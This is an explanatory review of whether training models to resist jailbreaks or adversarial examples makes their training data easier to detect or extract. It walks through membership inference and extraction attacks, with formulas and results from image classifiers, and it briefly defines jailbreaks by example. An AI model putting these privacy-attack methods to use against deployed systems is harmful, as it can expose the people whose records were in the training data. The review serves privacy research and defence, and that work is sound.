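# Does hardening language models against jailbreaks increase leakage of their training data?

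## How models leak training data and how leakage is measured

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to make it fail, so that it learns to handle them correctly. Image classifiers trained this way leak more about which images were in their training data than ordinary classifiers do. Whether the same is true of language models trained to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get answers a model would otherwise refuse) depends on which training data one means and what counts as a leak.

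### What a language model learns from, and when

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, the pretraining data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, describe it as a way to adapt a model trained on general text to a specific task. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, which Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, treat as a separate stage. The model produces answers, and training favours those that score well with human raters or an automatic check.

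Refusal training uses these later stages to teach a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak tries to get around this training, for example by wrapping the request in a story. Hardening is any further training meant to make a language model resist jailbreaks. Hardening data are the prompts, refusals, preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with the better one marked) and harmful answers used in that training. Hardening data and pretraining data could leak for different reasons, because the model learns from hardening data during hardening, whereas any pretraining text it holds was already there when hardening began.

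### Loss, and the simplest attack

Loss measures how badly a model does on a record, and training adjusts the model to lower it. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For a language model, the loss is the same quantity averaged over the tokens of a text. Because training lowers the loss on the training records specifically, the loss tends to end up lower on them than on comparable unseen records. The loss gap is the average loss on unseen data minus the average loss on training data. A model with a large gap has overfitted, meaning it has learned things about its training records that do not carry over to new ones.

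An attacker can exploit that difference through membership inference, which means guessing whether a given record was in a model's training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on patients with some disease, anyone who can tell that a person is in the training set learns that the person has it. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) sets the attack up as a game. Someone trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must say which it is. The membership advantage is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50 per cent, so it runs from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. It also equals the true positive rate (the share of members correctly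 called members) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly called members).

The simplest attack picks a threshold and calls a record a member if its loss falls below it. Yeom and colleagues also analysed a close relative of this attack for which the arithmetic comes out exactly. Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B. The attacker looks up the loss on the record and answers "non-member" with a probability equal to that loss divided by B. Across fresh records the attacker then answers "non-member" at a rate equal to the average unseen loss divided by B, and across training records at a rate equal to the average training loss divided by B. The difference between the two rates is the advantage:

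membership advantage = loss gap / B

If B = 5, for example, a loss gap of 0.1 gives the attacker an advantage of 2 per cent, or 51 per cent accuracy. A gap of 1.0 gives an advantage of 20 per cent, or 60 per cent accuracy. Any training method that widens the gap therefore makes even this crude attacker more accurate, which is the initial reason to suspect that adversarial training increases leakage.

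The equation describes one attacker, so it gives a lower bound on what the best attacker could do, but no upper bound. The logarithmic loss has to be capped before the result applies, because it grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model is private. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is sufficient for leakage but not necessary. Their proof uses a rigged training procedure that hides extra input–output pairs in the model, computed from the training records with a secret key. Anyone with the key can determine membership almost perfectly, while the model behaves nearly as before on ordinary data. Nobody would expect such sabotage to happen by accident, but the construction rules out a general theorem that models which generalise well keep their training sets private.

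In ordinary practice the gap remains a useful warning sign. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between the ratio of test loss to training loss and the success of a much stronger attack. It proposes using the ratio to monitor risk, which takes little compute because it doesn't require running an attack.

### Comparing each record with its own baseline

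That stronger attack is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It corrects a weakness in the loss threshold, which treats all records as equally hard. Almost any competent classifier will have a low loss on a plain photo of a ship, whether or not the photo was in its training set, and may still have a high loss on an odd photo after training on it.

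Their test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, shows the damage. They trained a classifier on half of the collection, and the threshold attack was right about 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker ought to be surest that they were members, it was right only 48 per cent of the time. It was always right about the 1 per cent with the highest loss, which it called non-members, so it could reliably recognise images outside the training set but not those in it.

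LiRA instead tests whether the model's loss is low for this particular record. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it. For each reference model, the attacker takes the probability p that the model assigns to the record's correct label and rescales it as log(p/(1 − p)), because the rescaled values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not. The attacker then queries the target model and computes how much more likely its rescaled probability is under the first curve than under the second. A high ratio is evidence that the target trained on the record. A version that takes less computation trains only models without the record and measures how unlikely the target's confidence would be if the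 target had not trained on it either.

Attacks that use reference models require a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for CIFAR-10, where training one takes minutes. For a large language model, training even one reference model may cost more than a research group can afford, so many studies of language models use weaker attacks that don't need reference models.

### How to score an attack

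This kind of attack gives each record a score, and the attacker calls a record a member if its score is above a chosen cut-off. The area under the curve (AUC) is a common summary of the attack's performance over all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Carlini and colleagues objected to AUC and accuracy because both are averages. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first can do real harm, and its AUC of about 0.51 looks harmless. They proposed reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as the share of members an attack catches when it may wrongly flag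 only one non-member in a thousand. By that measure, the loss threshold caught none of the CIFAR-10 members and LiRA caught 8.4 per cent, although their average accuracies were similar, at 59.4 and 63.8 per cent.

How well the loss gap predicts leakage also depends on the score used. Across three image collections, LiRA's AUC was higher where the gap between training and test accuracy was larger. At low false positive rates, however, the CIFAR-10 classifiers were easier to attack than the ImageNet ones, even though their gap was much smaller (both had perfect training accuracy, but test accuracy was 90 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 65 per cent for ImageNet). The gap seems to be a better guide to leakage for the average record than for the most exposed ones. Comparing a hardened model with its original on the gap or the AUC alone could therefore miss a change confined to a few records.

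In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) extend this objection with the example of a program that reveals whether one particular person was in the data and nothing about anyone else. An attack on this program can have a true positive rate that exceeds its false positive rate by at most one divided by the number of records tested, so the program looks safer as that number grows, even though that one person has no privacy. They propose planting canaries, artificial records that mimic the most vulnerable data, and measuring the attack's success on those alone. When they re-examined five privacy defences using canaries and attacks adapted to each defence, they found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by an order of magnitude.

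The choice of non-members can also distort results. Several studies of language models used text published after a model's training ended as non-members and reported an AUC of around 0.8. But newer text differs from older text in subject and wording, so an attack can succeed by detecting when a text was written rather than whether the model trained on it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by pretraining more than 4,000 small language models on random halves of fixed pools of text, so that members and non-members differed only by chance.

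### Extraction

Membership inference never produces the record itself, whereas extraction means getting a model to output training text verbatim or nearly so. A model has memorised specific training text if it stores that text and could reproduce it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, stress that memorisation is broader than extraction. A successful extraction is evidence that the text is in the model, but when an extraction fails, another method might still have worked.

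The usual test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Researchers give the model the first part of a passage from its training data (the prefix), have it continue by always choosing the most probable next token, and check whether its next 50 tokens exactly match those in the original (the suffix). Fifty tokens came to about 25 words in that paper's data. Tests today commonly use a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.

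A match does not always mean memorisation, because some suffixes are easy to guess. GPT-2, an older model trained on a different dataset, completed about 6 per cent of Carlini and colleagues' test passages, mostly number sequences and repetitions. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40 per cent. The test set deliberately over-represented text with many duplicates, so neither figure is a rate for training data as a whole. A failure to complete a passage is also hard to interpret, because a longer prefix might have extracted it. When Carlini and colleagues lengthened the prefix from 50 to 450 tokens, the share of passages extracted from their largest model rose from 33 to 65 per cent. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) adds that text placed around the prefix can expose a passage that the prefix alone does not extract, or suppress one that it does.

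Another problem is that deployed models usually pick the next token at random in proportion to its probability, and people can ask the same thing many times. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. The chance of producing the whole suffix in one try is the product of the chances of its tokens, each given the text before it. If that product is q, the chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n tries is

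1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In one of their examples, the model always chose the most probable token and reproduced the training text for 36 tokens. It then chose a wrong token, because it had ranked the true one second. The standard test counts this as a failure. Under random sampling, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the full suffix, so an attacker would need about six tries on average, and 14 for a 90 per cent chance of success. One pass of the model over the passage gives all the token probabilities, so this can be calculated without sampling.

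Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted when the model has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of producing its 50-token suffix. This threshold is stricter than it looks because the probabilities of all 50 tokens are multiplied together. A model that gave each token a 90 per cent chance would produce the whole suffix only about 0.5 per cent of the time. To reach the threshold, the tokens need an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 87 per cent, which almost never happens with ordinary prose that the model has not memorised.

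A graded score like this suits a before-and-after comparison because it can show a fall from 60 per cent to 20 where the standard test might return "yes" both times. Prefix tests are harder to apply to hardened models, though, because they suit models that simply continue a text, the only kind Cooper and colleagues tested. A chatbot given half a page of a novel may instead comment on the novel or refuse. Its low score then reflects its style of reply as much as what it has memorised.

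### Detectable and extractable are different things

The two attacks also require different knowledge. According to *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), membership inference needs a candidate record and reveals only whether it was in the training data, while extraction needs a long enough prefix and a way to check that the output is genuine. Hardening could plausibly affect only one of them, for instance if a model learned to refuse to recite a passage while its loss on that passage stayed as low as before.

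Experiments have found that membership inference can succeed where extraction fails, and the reverse. In the study with 4,000 reference models, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members for a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were members. They then tried the prefix test on them and could not extract any with meaningful probability. Even for the easiest text, an attacker would need about 230,000 tries to have a 90 per cent chance of success, or roughly a one in 100,000 chance per try. The model was small and had seen each text once, so the result may not carry over to text that a large model has seen many times. But the result makes sense, because a drop in loss can stand out against reference models and still be far too small to make the model produce the text.

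Conversely, a model can output text that no particular record accounts for. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model, collected passages that it completed word for word, deleted every exact copy of them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments had survived the deletion, and some passages followed patterns that any good model could continue. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches lowered the share to about 1 per cent.

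Passages that appear in many documents are poor targets for membership inference. If the same wording is in twenty other documents, reference models trained without one of them will still have learned it, and LiRA's two curves, for models trained with and without the target document, will nearly coincide. Extracting training text still implies membership by definition, as Cooper and colleagues say, but only in the sense that the sequence was somewhere in the training data. They do not claim to know which source it came from.

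*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) most cleanly separates outputting a canary's content from revealing whether it was in the training data, though in an artificial setting. The researchers fine-tuned 128 versions of GPT-2 on overlapping parts of a private text collection, with each record in the data of exactly half the versions. One secretly chosen version generated the output, and the system added noise to its token choices according to how much the 128 versions disagreed. Ordinary fine-tuning did not make the models memorise the planted canaries, so the researchers forced the versions whose data contained a canary to predict its one-token payload. Without noise, the payload's appearance revealed membership almost perfectly. At the strongest noise setting in that test, the payload still appeared about half the time, whether or not the chosen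 version's data contained the canary, and the membership advantage was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

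## Why adversarially trained classifiers reveal their training records

An image classifier that labels 95 per cent of ordinary test images correctly may mislabel nearly all of them after someone changes their pixels by amounts too small to notice. These altered images are called adversarial examples. Training on them makes a model harder to fool but also more dependent on the particular images in its training set, and membership inference can detect that dependence.

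### Training on the worst nearby input

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss on images x with correct labels y as low as possible. Adversarial training first lets an opponent add a perturbation δ to each image. The perturbation may change no pixel by more than a fixed budget ε. The result is a min-max problem:

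min over θ: average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε: loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner step of adversarial training searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. If the worst-case loss on an image is small, no perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify it. Some methods of hardening language models adapt the same objective to text.

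For a neural network nobody can solve the inner step exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It repeats one update several times:

x_next = Π[ x_now + η · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x_now) ]

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. Each step moves every pixel by a small amount η in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps with η = 2 and ε = 8. Without the projection, seven steps could have moved a pixel by 14.

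The outer step updates the parameters on the perturbed image, keeping its original label. The model has changed by the next time the image is used, so training computes a new perturbation. Danskin's theorem implies that lowering the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but in the experiments the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily. The trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3 per cent of clean test images and 45.8 per cent of those perturbed by a 20-step PGD attack.

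### Why the protection stays near the training images

Ideally, the average in the min-max problem would cover every image the model might be given, but training can only compute it over the training set. Training therefore makes the model's predictions stable in a small neighbourhood around each training image, without guaranteeing the same stability around other images.

On CIFAR-10, much of the stability that adversarial training produces on training images does not carry over to test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that classified almost all perturbed training images correctly but only 47 per cent of perturbed test images, a gap of about 50 points. It classified about 87 per cent of clean test images correctly, so the perturbations caused most of its errors on perturbed test images.

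Schmidt and colleagues also proved that in a simple setting no training method could avoid the problem. They considered two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in d dimensions. The scatter makes single points noisy, but one labelled example is still enough to train a classifier with 1 per cent error on clean points. Any learning algorithm needs roughly √d times as many examples to produce a classifier that resists perturbations of a fixed size. A classifier built from a single example has weights that are mostly that example's random noise. On a fresh clean point, the effects of the noise largely cancel across the d coordinates. But an adversary can nudge every coordinate in the direction where the noise does harm, so that the effects add up. More examples help because averaging over them shrinks the noise.

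The gap between training and test accuracy depends on the data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, adversarial training reached about 90 per cent accuracy on perturbed test images, and the gap was small.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) connected this failure to privacy. Adversarial training fits the model's answer throughout a neighbourhood of each training image rather than only at the image itself, so leaving an image out should change the model more than it would in ordinary training. A record with more influence on the model is easier to recognise as a member of the training set.

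This argument about influence is equivalent, on average, to the argument about the loss gap. Suppose someone trains a model, replaces one training record with a fresh one, retrains, and measures how much the loss on the removed record has risen. Before the swap, the expected loss on that record equals the average training loss. After the swap, the model has never seen the record, so the expected loss equals the average loss on unseen data. The expected rise is therefore exactly the loss gap, an equality that Yeom and colleagues used in their proofs. If adversarial training makes the typical record more influential in this sense, it must widen the gap, and the simple loss-based attack becomes proportionally more accurate.

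There is some theory to suggest that it does. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, derived an upper limit on the loss gap for perturbed inputs:

loss gap ≤ (2LKε + 2L²/n) × (sum of the training step sizes)

n is the number of training records, L limits how fast the loss can change as the parameters change, and K limits how fast its gradient can change as the input changes. When the budget ε is zero, only the term 2L²/n remains, and it shrinks as n grows. A nonzero budget adds the term 2LKε, which grows with ε and is not reduced by more data. Both terms accumulate with every training step. This fits the common observation that, partway through adversarial training, accuracy on perturbed test images starts to fall while accuracy on perturbed training images is still rising.

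The formula gives only an upper bound on the gap, so the actual gap could be small. This version also assumes a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks don't have. However, Xiao and colleagues proved a lower bound on how far swapping one record can move the trained parameters, so the extra term is less likely to be just the result of a loose proof. The evidence that actual classifiers leak more comes from experiments.

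### Six defences and three attacks

Song and colleagues used three image collections. Yale Face contains greyscale photographs of 38 people under different lighting, and they used 1,900 for training and 514 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 pictures of clothing for training and 10,000 for testing, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour images for training and 10,000 for testing. The perturbation budget was 8/255 of the full pixel range for Yale Face and CIFAR-10, and a tenth of the range for Fashion-MNIST.

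They tested six ways of making a classifier robust. Three train on adversarial examples found by an attack:

- PGD adversarial training works as described above.
- Distributional adversarial training replaces the strict budget with a penalty on large perturbations.
- Difference-based adversarial training, also known as TRADES, keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty when the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions differ.

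The other three are verifiable defences, which compute a guaranteed upper limit on the loss anywhere within the budget and train the model to lower that limit. One derives the limit from a dual optimisation problem, and another uses abstract interpretation (a technique for reasoning about all possible inputs to a program at once). The third, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could take.

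All three membership inference attacks call an image a member if the model's confidence in the correct label exceeds a threshold. The clean-input attack uses the unmodified image. The perturbed-input attack first runs PGD on the image, within the perturbation budget used in training, and uses the resulting confidence. The worst-case attack uses a verifiable defence's procedure to find a guaranteed lower limit on the confidence within that budget, so it works only against classifiers with such a defence. Song and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, so their figures describe a well-tuned attacker. A real attacker would have to estimate the threshold by training similar models.

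These are their results for ordinary training and PGD adversarial training, in per cent. The last column shows the membership advantage calculated from the higher of the two attack accuracies.

| Classifier | Accuracy on perturbed training images | Accuracy on perturbed test images | Clean-input attack accuracy | Perturbed-input attack accuracy | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0 | 0 | 57.43 | 50.86 | 14.86 |
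| CIFAR-10, PGD | 96.08 | 46.61 | 74.89 | 75.67 | 51.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 4.35 | 4.14 | 57.12 | 50.95 | 14.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 96.91 | 68.06 | 58.32 | 64.49 | 28.98 |
| Yale Face, ordinary | 4.53 | 2.92 | 55.85 | 54.27 | 11.70 |
| Yale Face, PGD | 99.00 | 77.63 | 61.69 | 68.83 | 37.66 |

The attack's advantage is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, the advantage is 2 × (57.43 − 50) = 14.86 per cent against the ordinary classifier and 2 × (75.67 − 50) = 51.34 per cent against the robust one. This is a 3.5-fold increase, although accuracy rose by only 18 points, because the advantage excludes the 50 per cent from guessing. The advantage doubled on Fashion-MNIST and rose 3.2-fold on Yale Face.

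The other two defences that train on adversarial examples also increased leakage on every dataset, usually by less. On CIFAR-10, the best attack reached about 67 per cent accuracy against each of them. Leakage also increased for a classifier trained on smartphone motion data, rather than images, to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. There, PGD training raised the advantage from 10.72 to 20.26 per cent.

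### Why perturbing the image helps the attacker

Perturbing an image before testing its membership made the attack more accurate against all three PGD-trained classifiers and less accurate against all three ordinary ones. An ordinary classifier is not trained to resist perturbations, so PGD sharply lowers its confidence on members and non-members alike. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on perturbed images was zero for both groups. The perturbation removes most of the difference in confidence that existed on the clean images, and the attack's accuracy falls to 50.86 per cent, barely better than guessing.

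When images are perturbed, a robust classifier stays confident on most members, because it was trained to resist perturbations of them, but loses confidence on many non-members. An attacker could even ignore confidence and label an image a member whenever its perturbed version is still classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 this rule would flag 96.08 per cent of members and 46.61 per cent of non-members, for an advantage of 49.47 per cent, nearly as high as the 51.34 per cent from the tuned confidence threshold. On Fashion-MNIST the rule would give an advantage of 28.85 per cent, against 28.98 measured with the threshold. In these two cases, nearly all the advantage comes from robustness failing to generalise to new images. On Yale Face the rule would give 21.37 per cent against a measured 37.66, so the confidence values there must carry considerable further information.

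Distributional training on CIFAR-10 is an exception, but it is consistent with the explanation. It protected only about 41 per cent of the training images, so perturbation also destroyed the model's confidence on most of them. As a result, the attack did better with clean inputs than with perturbed ones (67.16 against 64.24 per cent).

The share of the effect that appears without any perturbation varies widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10 nearly all of it appears, with the accuracy of the clean-input attack rising from 57.43 to 74.89 per cent. Song and colleagues found that test images whose label PGD could change tended to have a high loss even before perturbation. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy of the clean-input attack rose by little more than a percentage point. An auditor who queried that classifier only with clean images would have concluded that adversarial training had hardly affected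 privacy.

The attacker needs only a rough idea of the budget used in training. Against the Yale Face classifiers, which were trained with a budget of 8, the attack worked best with a budget of 9 or 10. Attackers can also extract more information by perturbing an image towards each wrong label in turn, because this shows how close the image lies to every class boundary instead of only the nearest. Song and colleagues trained a small network for each CIFAR-10 class to guess from the nine resulting outputs whether an image was in the training data. The networks' accuracy ranged from 69 to 91 per cent, and they beat the other attacks in all ten classes.

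### When a robust classifier fits its data badly

The study's largest increase in leakage came from interval bound propagation on Yale Face. The worst-case attack reached 76.05 per cent accuracy, an advantage of 52.10 per cent, about 4.5 times the ordinary classifier's 11.70 per cent. The defence could guarantee a correct answer for every perturbation within the budget on 89.58 per cent of training images but only 36.77 per cent of test images, and this gap again made membership easy to infer.

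On Fashion-MNIST, however, none of the three verifiable defences increased leakage. The best attack against any of them was right 52.67 per cent of the time, compared with 57.12 per cent for the ordinary classifier. The defended classifiers had learned their training data poorly, with accuracy below 90 per cent on clean training images and only slightly lower on test images, so an attacker had little difference to detect. The paper's claim that all six defences increase leakage therefore holds for each defence on at least one dataset, but not for every combination of defence and dataset.

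To check this explanation, Song and colleagues made the training data easier for a verifiable defence to fit, using only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and perturbation budgets of at most 1.5 out of 255. Attack accuracy was 71.50 per cent against the ordinary classifier, which had already overfitted this small set. Against the defended classifier, attack accuracy rose to 78.50 per cent at a budget of 0.75, then fell to 72.69 per cent at 1.5 as the classifier's accuracy on its own training images also began to drop.

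Model capacity, roughly the size of the network, matters for the same reason. A boundary that must stay some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same label, in which case they would leak nothing. In Song and colleagues' tests with PGD training on CIFAR-10, wider networks fitted the perturbed training images better and leaked more. With a budget of 2 out of 255, a network twice the base width could fit the training data, while a budget of 8 required one eight times the base width.

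### Budget, share of perturbed images and single records

When the network was wide enough to fit the data, a larger perturbation budget increased leakage. On CIFAR-10, the perturbed-input attack was right 66.54 per cent of the time at a budget of 2, 72.43 per cent at 4 and 75.67 per cent at 8. These accuracies correspond to advantages of 33, 45 and 51 per cent. Even at the smallest budget, the advantage was more than double the 15 per cent for the ordinary classifier, although clean test accuracy fell by only about one point.

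Leakage also grew with the share of training images that PGD perturbed. The best attack was right 67.20 per cent of the time when PGD perturbed half of them and 72.22 per cent when it perturbed three quarters. The additional adversarial training mostly improved accuracy on the training images themselves. Going from half to all of the training images raised accuracy on perturbed training images from 76 to 96 per cent, but raised accuracy on perturbed test images only from 43 to 47 per cent.

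To test the influence of single records directly, Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class, retrained the classifier, and measured how much its confidence on each removed image changed. They did this six times, for 60 images in all, with both PGD and ordinary training. Confidence changed more under PGD training, as the explanation predicts. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, but it is limited. The test covered only 60 of 50,000 images, and each measurement relied on one retrained model, so some of the change may come from randomness in training.

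Later work tested many more images with LiRA, the attack based on reference models. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, confirmed that adversarially trained classifiers leak more than ordinary ones, but they dispute that greater robustness always means greater leakage. Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, found that LiRA identified 20 per cent of the training images of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier while wrongly flagging one in a thousand images from outside the training set. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes and fewer images of each, it identified 67 per cent.

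Robust models may also expose what their training data look like through model inversion, in which an attacker uses a face classifier and an image generator to reconstruct a recognisable face of someone in the training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked 13 kinds of classifier, including two with adversarial training. Under the standard attack, the adversarially trained models leaked far less than an earlier formula predicted from their robustness. Changing the attack's loss function and step size, and scoring the faces with a robust classifier, brought leakage much closer to the prediction across all 13. The formula's fit rose from 0.32 to 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

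Robust classifiers probably leak more because they rely more on features that people can see, which help an attacker reconstruct a face. This reconstruction does not require a loss gap. The result supports a link between robustness and leakage, but the reconstruction reveals a person's appearance without showing whether any particular photograph was in the training set.

### What reduces the leakage

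Temperature scaling is the easiest countermeasure to apply of those Song and colleagues tried. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant greater than 1 before turning them into probabilities, which lowers the model's confidence without changing any predicted label. On Yale Face and Fashion-MNIST, higher temperatures made both the clean-input and the perturbed-input attack less accurate. But because the labels stay the same, scaling cannot stop an attacker who only checks whether the model still predicts the correct label after a perturbation. On Fashion-MNIST, that check gives an advantage of almost 29 per cent.

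Regularisation addresses the cause of the leakage by making robustness carry over better to new images. Song and colleagues tested a version that penalises the model when its raw scores for clean and perturbed images follow different distributions. On Yale Face, it raised accuracy on perturbed test images from 77.63 to 88.52 per cent and cut the best attack's accuracy from 68.83 to 63.14 per cent. The attack's remaining advantage, 26 per cent, was still more than twice its advantage against the ordinary classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, the best attack's accuracy fell from 64.49 to 51.49 per cent, below the 57.12 per cent for the ordinary classifier, while accuracy on perturbed test images rose by more than ten points. Accuracy on clean test images fell by about four points.

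Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much any single record can affect the trained model, but it works badly with adversarial training. When Luo and Li applied PGD training to CIFAR-10 with a small amount of the random noise that differential privacy requires, accuracy on clean test images dropped from 81 to 39 per cent. They traced much of the damage from such noise to typical images, which already carried little privacy risk. Their own method penalises large differences in loss between the images in a training batch, because images with unusually high loss tend to be the ones a model memorises. It cut the share of CIFAR-10 members that LiRA identified from 20 to 12 per cent and lowered accuracy by about one point on both clean and perturbed images. On CIFAR-100, the share fell only from 67 to 65 per cent.

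Song and colleagues left open whether robustness always reduces privacy. It did not in their Fashion-MNIST experiment with regularisation. *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) proves that, for a simple kind of data, adversarial training can widen or narrow the loss gap, depending on the perturbation budget and the size of the training set.

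## When the effect on classifiers shrinks, vanishes or reverses

In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, Hayes (2020) worked out when adversarial training widens or narrows the loss gap, using artificial data simple enough for exact calculation. Hayes then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers.

### A case where the gap can be calculated

Each record in Hayes's model has features and a label y, which is +1 or −1. Every feature equals yμ plus random noise with standard deviation σ, so if μ is small, a single feature only weakly indicates the label. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight between −γ and γ, adds up the results and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The loss is −y times the total.

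For each feature, let m be the average of y times that feature over the n training records. Ordinary training sets the feature's weight to γ if m is positive and −γ if m is negative. In adversarial training, an opponent may shift the feature by up to ε in the harmful direction. The feature then helps only if m is more than ε from zero, so training sets the weight to γ when m is above ε, −γ when m is below −ε, and zero in between.

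The loss gap reflects the influence of the particular training records on the weights. That influence is strongest when m is likely to fall close to a value at which the weight jumps. Across possible training sets, m follows a bell curve centred on μ, which becomes narrower as n grows. In ordinary training the jump is at zero, a distance μ from the centre. In adversarial training the main jump is at ε. A small budget brings the jump closer to the centre, so the weight depends more on which records happened to be in the training set. A budget above 2μ puts the jump further from the centre than zero is. The ratio of the two gaps is:

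adversarial gap / ordinary gap = ½ [ exp(nε(2μ − ε) / 2σ²) + exp(−nε(2μ + ε) / 2σ²) ]

Suppose μ = 0.1 and σ = 1. With a budget of 0.05, the adversarial gap is 3 per cent smaller than the ordinary gap at 50 training records, equal to it at about 105, and 21 times as large at 1,000. Both gaps shrink towards zero as the training set grows, but the ordinary gap shrinks much faster. With a budget of 0.2, the adversarial gap is smaller at every training set size. It is 57 per cent of the ordinary gap at 50 records and 50 per cent at 1,000.

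The ratio above corrects an error in Hayes's formula. When m is between −ε and ε, that formula reverses the weight's sign, but a weight of zero gives a lower worst-case loss. The correction removes some negative gaps that Hayes derived for large budgets, but it never changes which kind of training has the larger gap.

At large budgets, the classifier leaks little because it has learned little, which makes the reversal less encouraging. Once ε exceeds μ, the opponent can push the average record of one class past the midpoint between the classes, and adversarial training sets most weights to zero. Hayes concedes that perturbations this large can change which class a point belongs to. In Hayes's simulations, classifiers trained with large budgets still labelled clean test points correctly, perhaps because their training stopped short of the exact minimum.

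### The same pattern on small image collections

Hayes then trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 subsets of various sizes. One version used ordinary training, and two used adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, one against ten-step PGD and the other against a single-step attack. The attacker estimated one loss threshold from a separate model trained on similar data.

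With 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 training images, the robust classifiers leaked less than the ordinary one. Leakage fell for both kinds as the training set grew, but faster for the ordinary classifier, so the robust ones leaked more on large training sets. This matches the calculation for small budgets. An ordinary network probably overfits a few hundred images so badly that adversarial training can hardly make the overfitting worse. The exception has limited practical value because few developers would deploy an image classifier trained from scratch on 500 pictures.

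The loss gap also predicted the attack's success imperfectly. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, a larger gap was associated with lower attack accuracy, which Hayes attributed to the weakness of the attacks. The two measures agreed more closely on CIFAR-100.

### Robust overfitting

The length of training also matters, because accuracy on perturbed test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls, which researchers call robust overfitting. Hayes summarises experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), who found that the gap between training and test error was larger on perturbed images than on clean ones.

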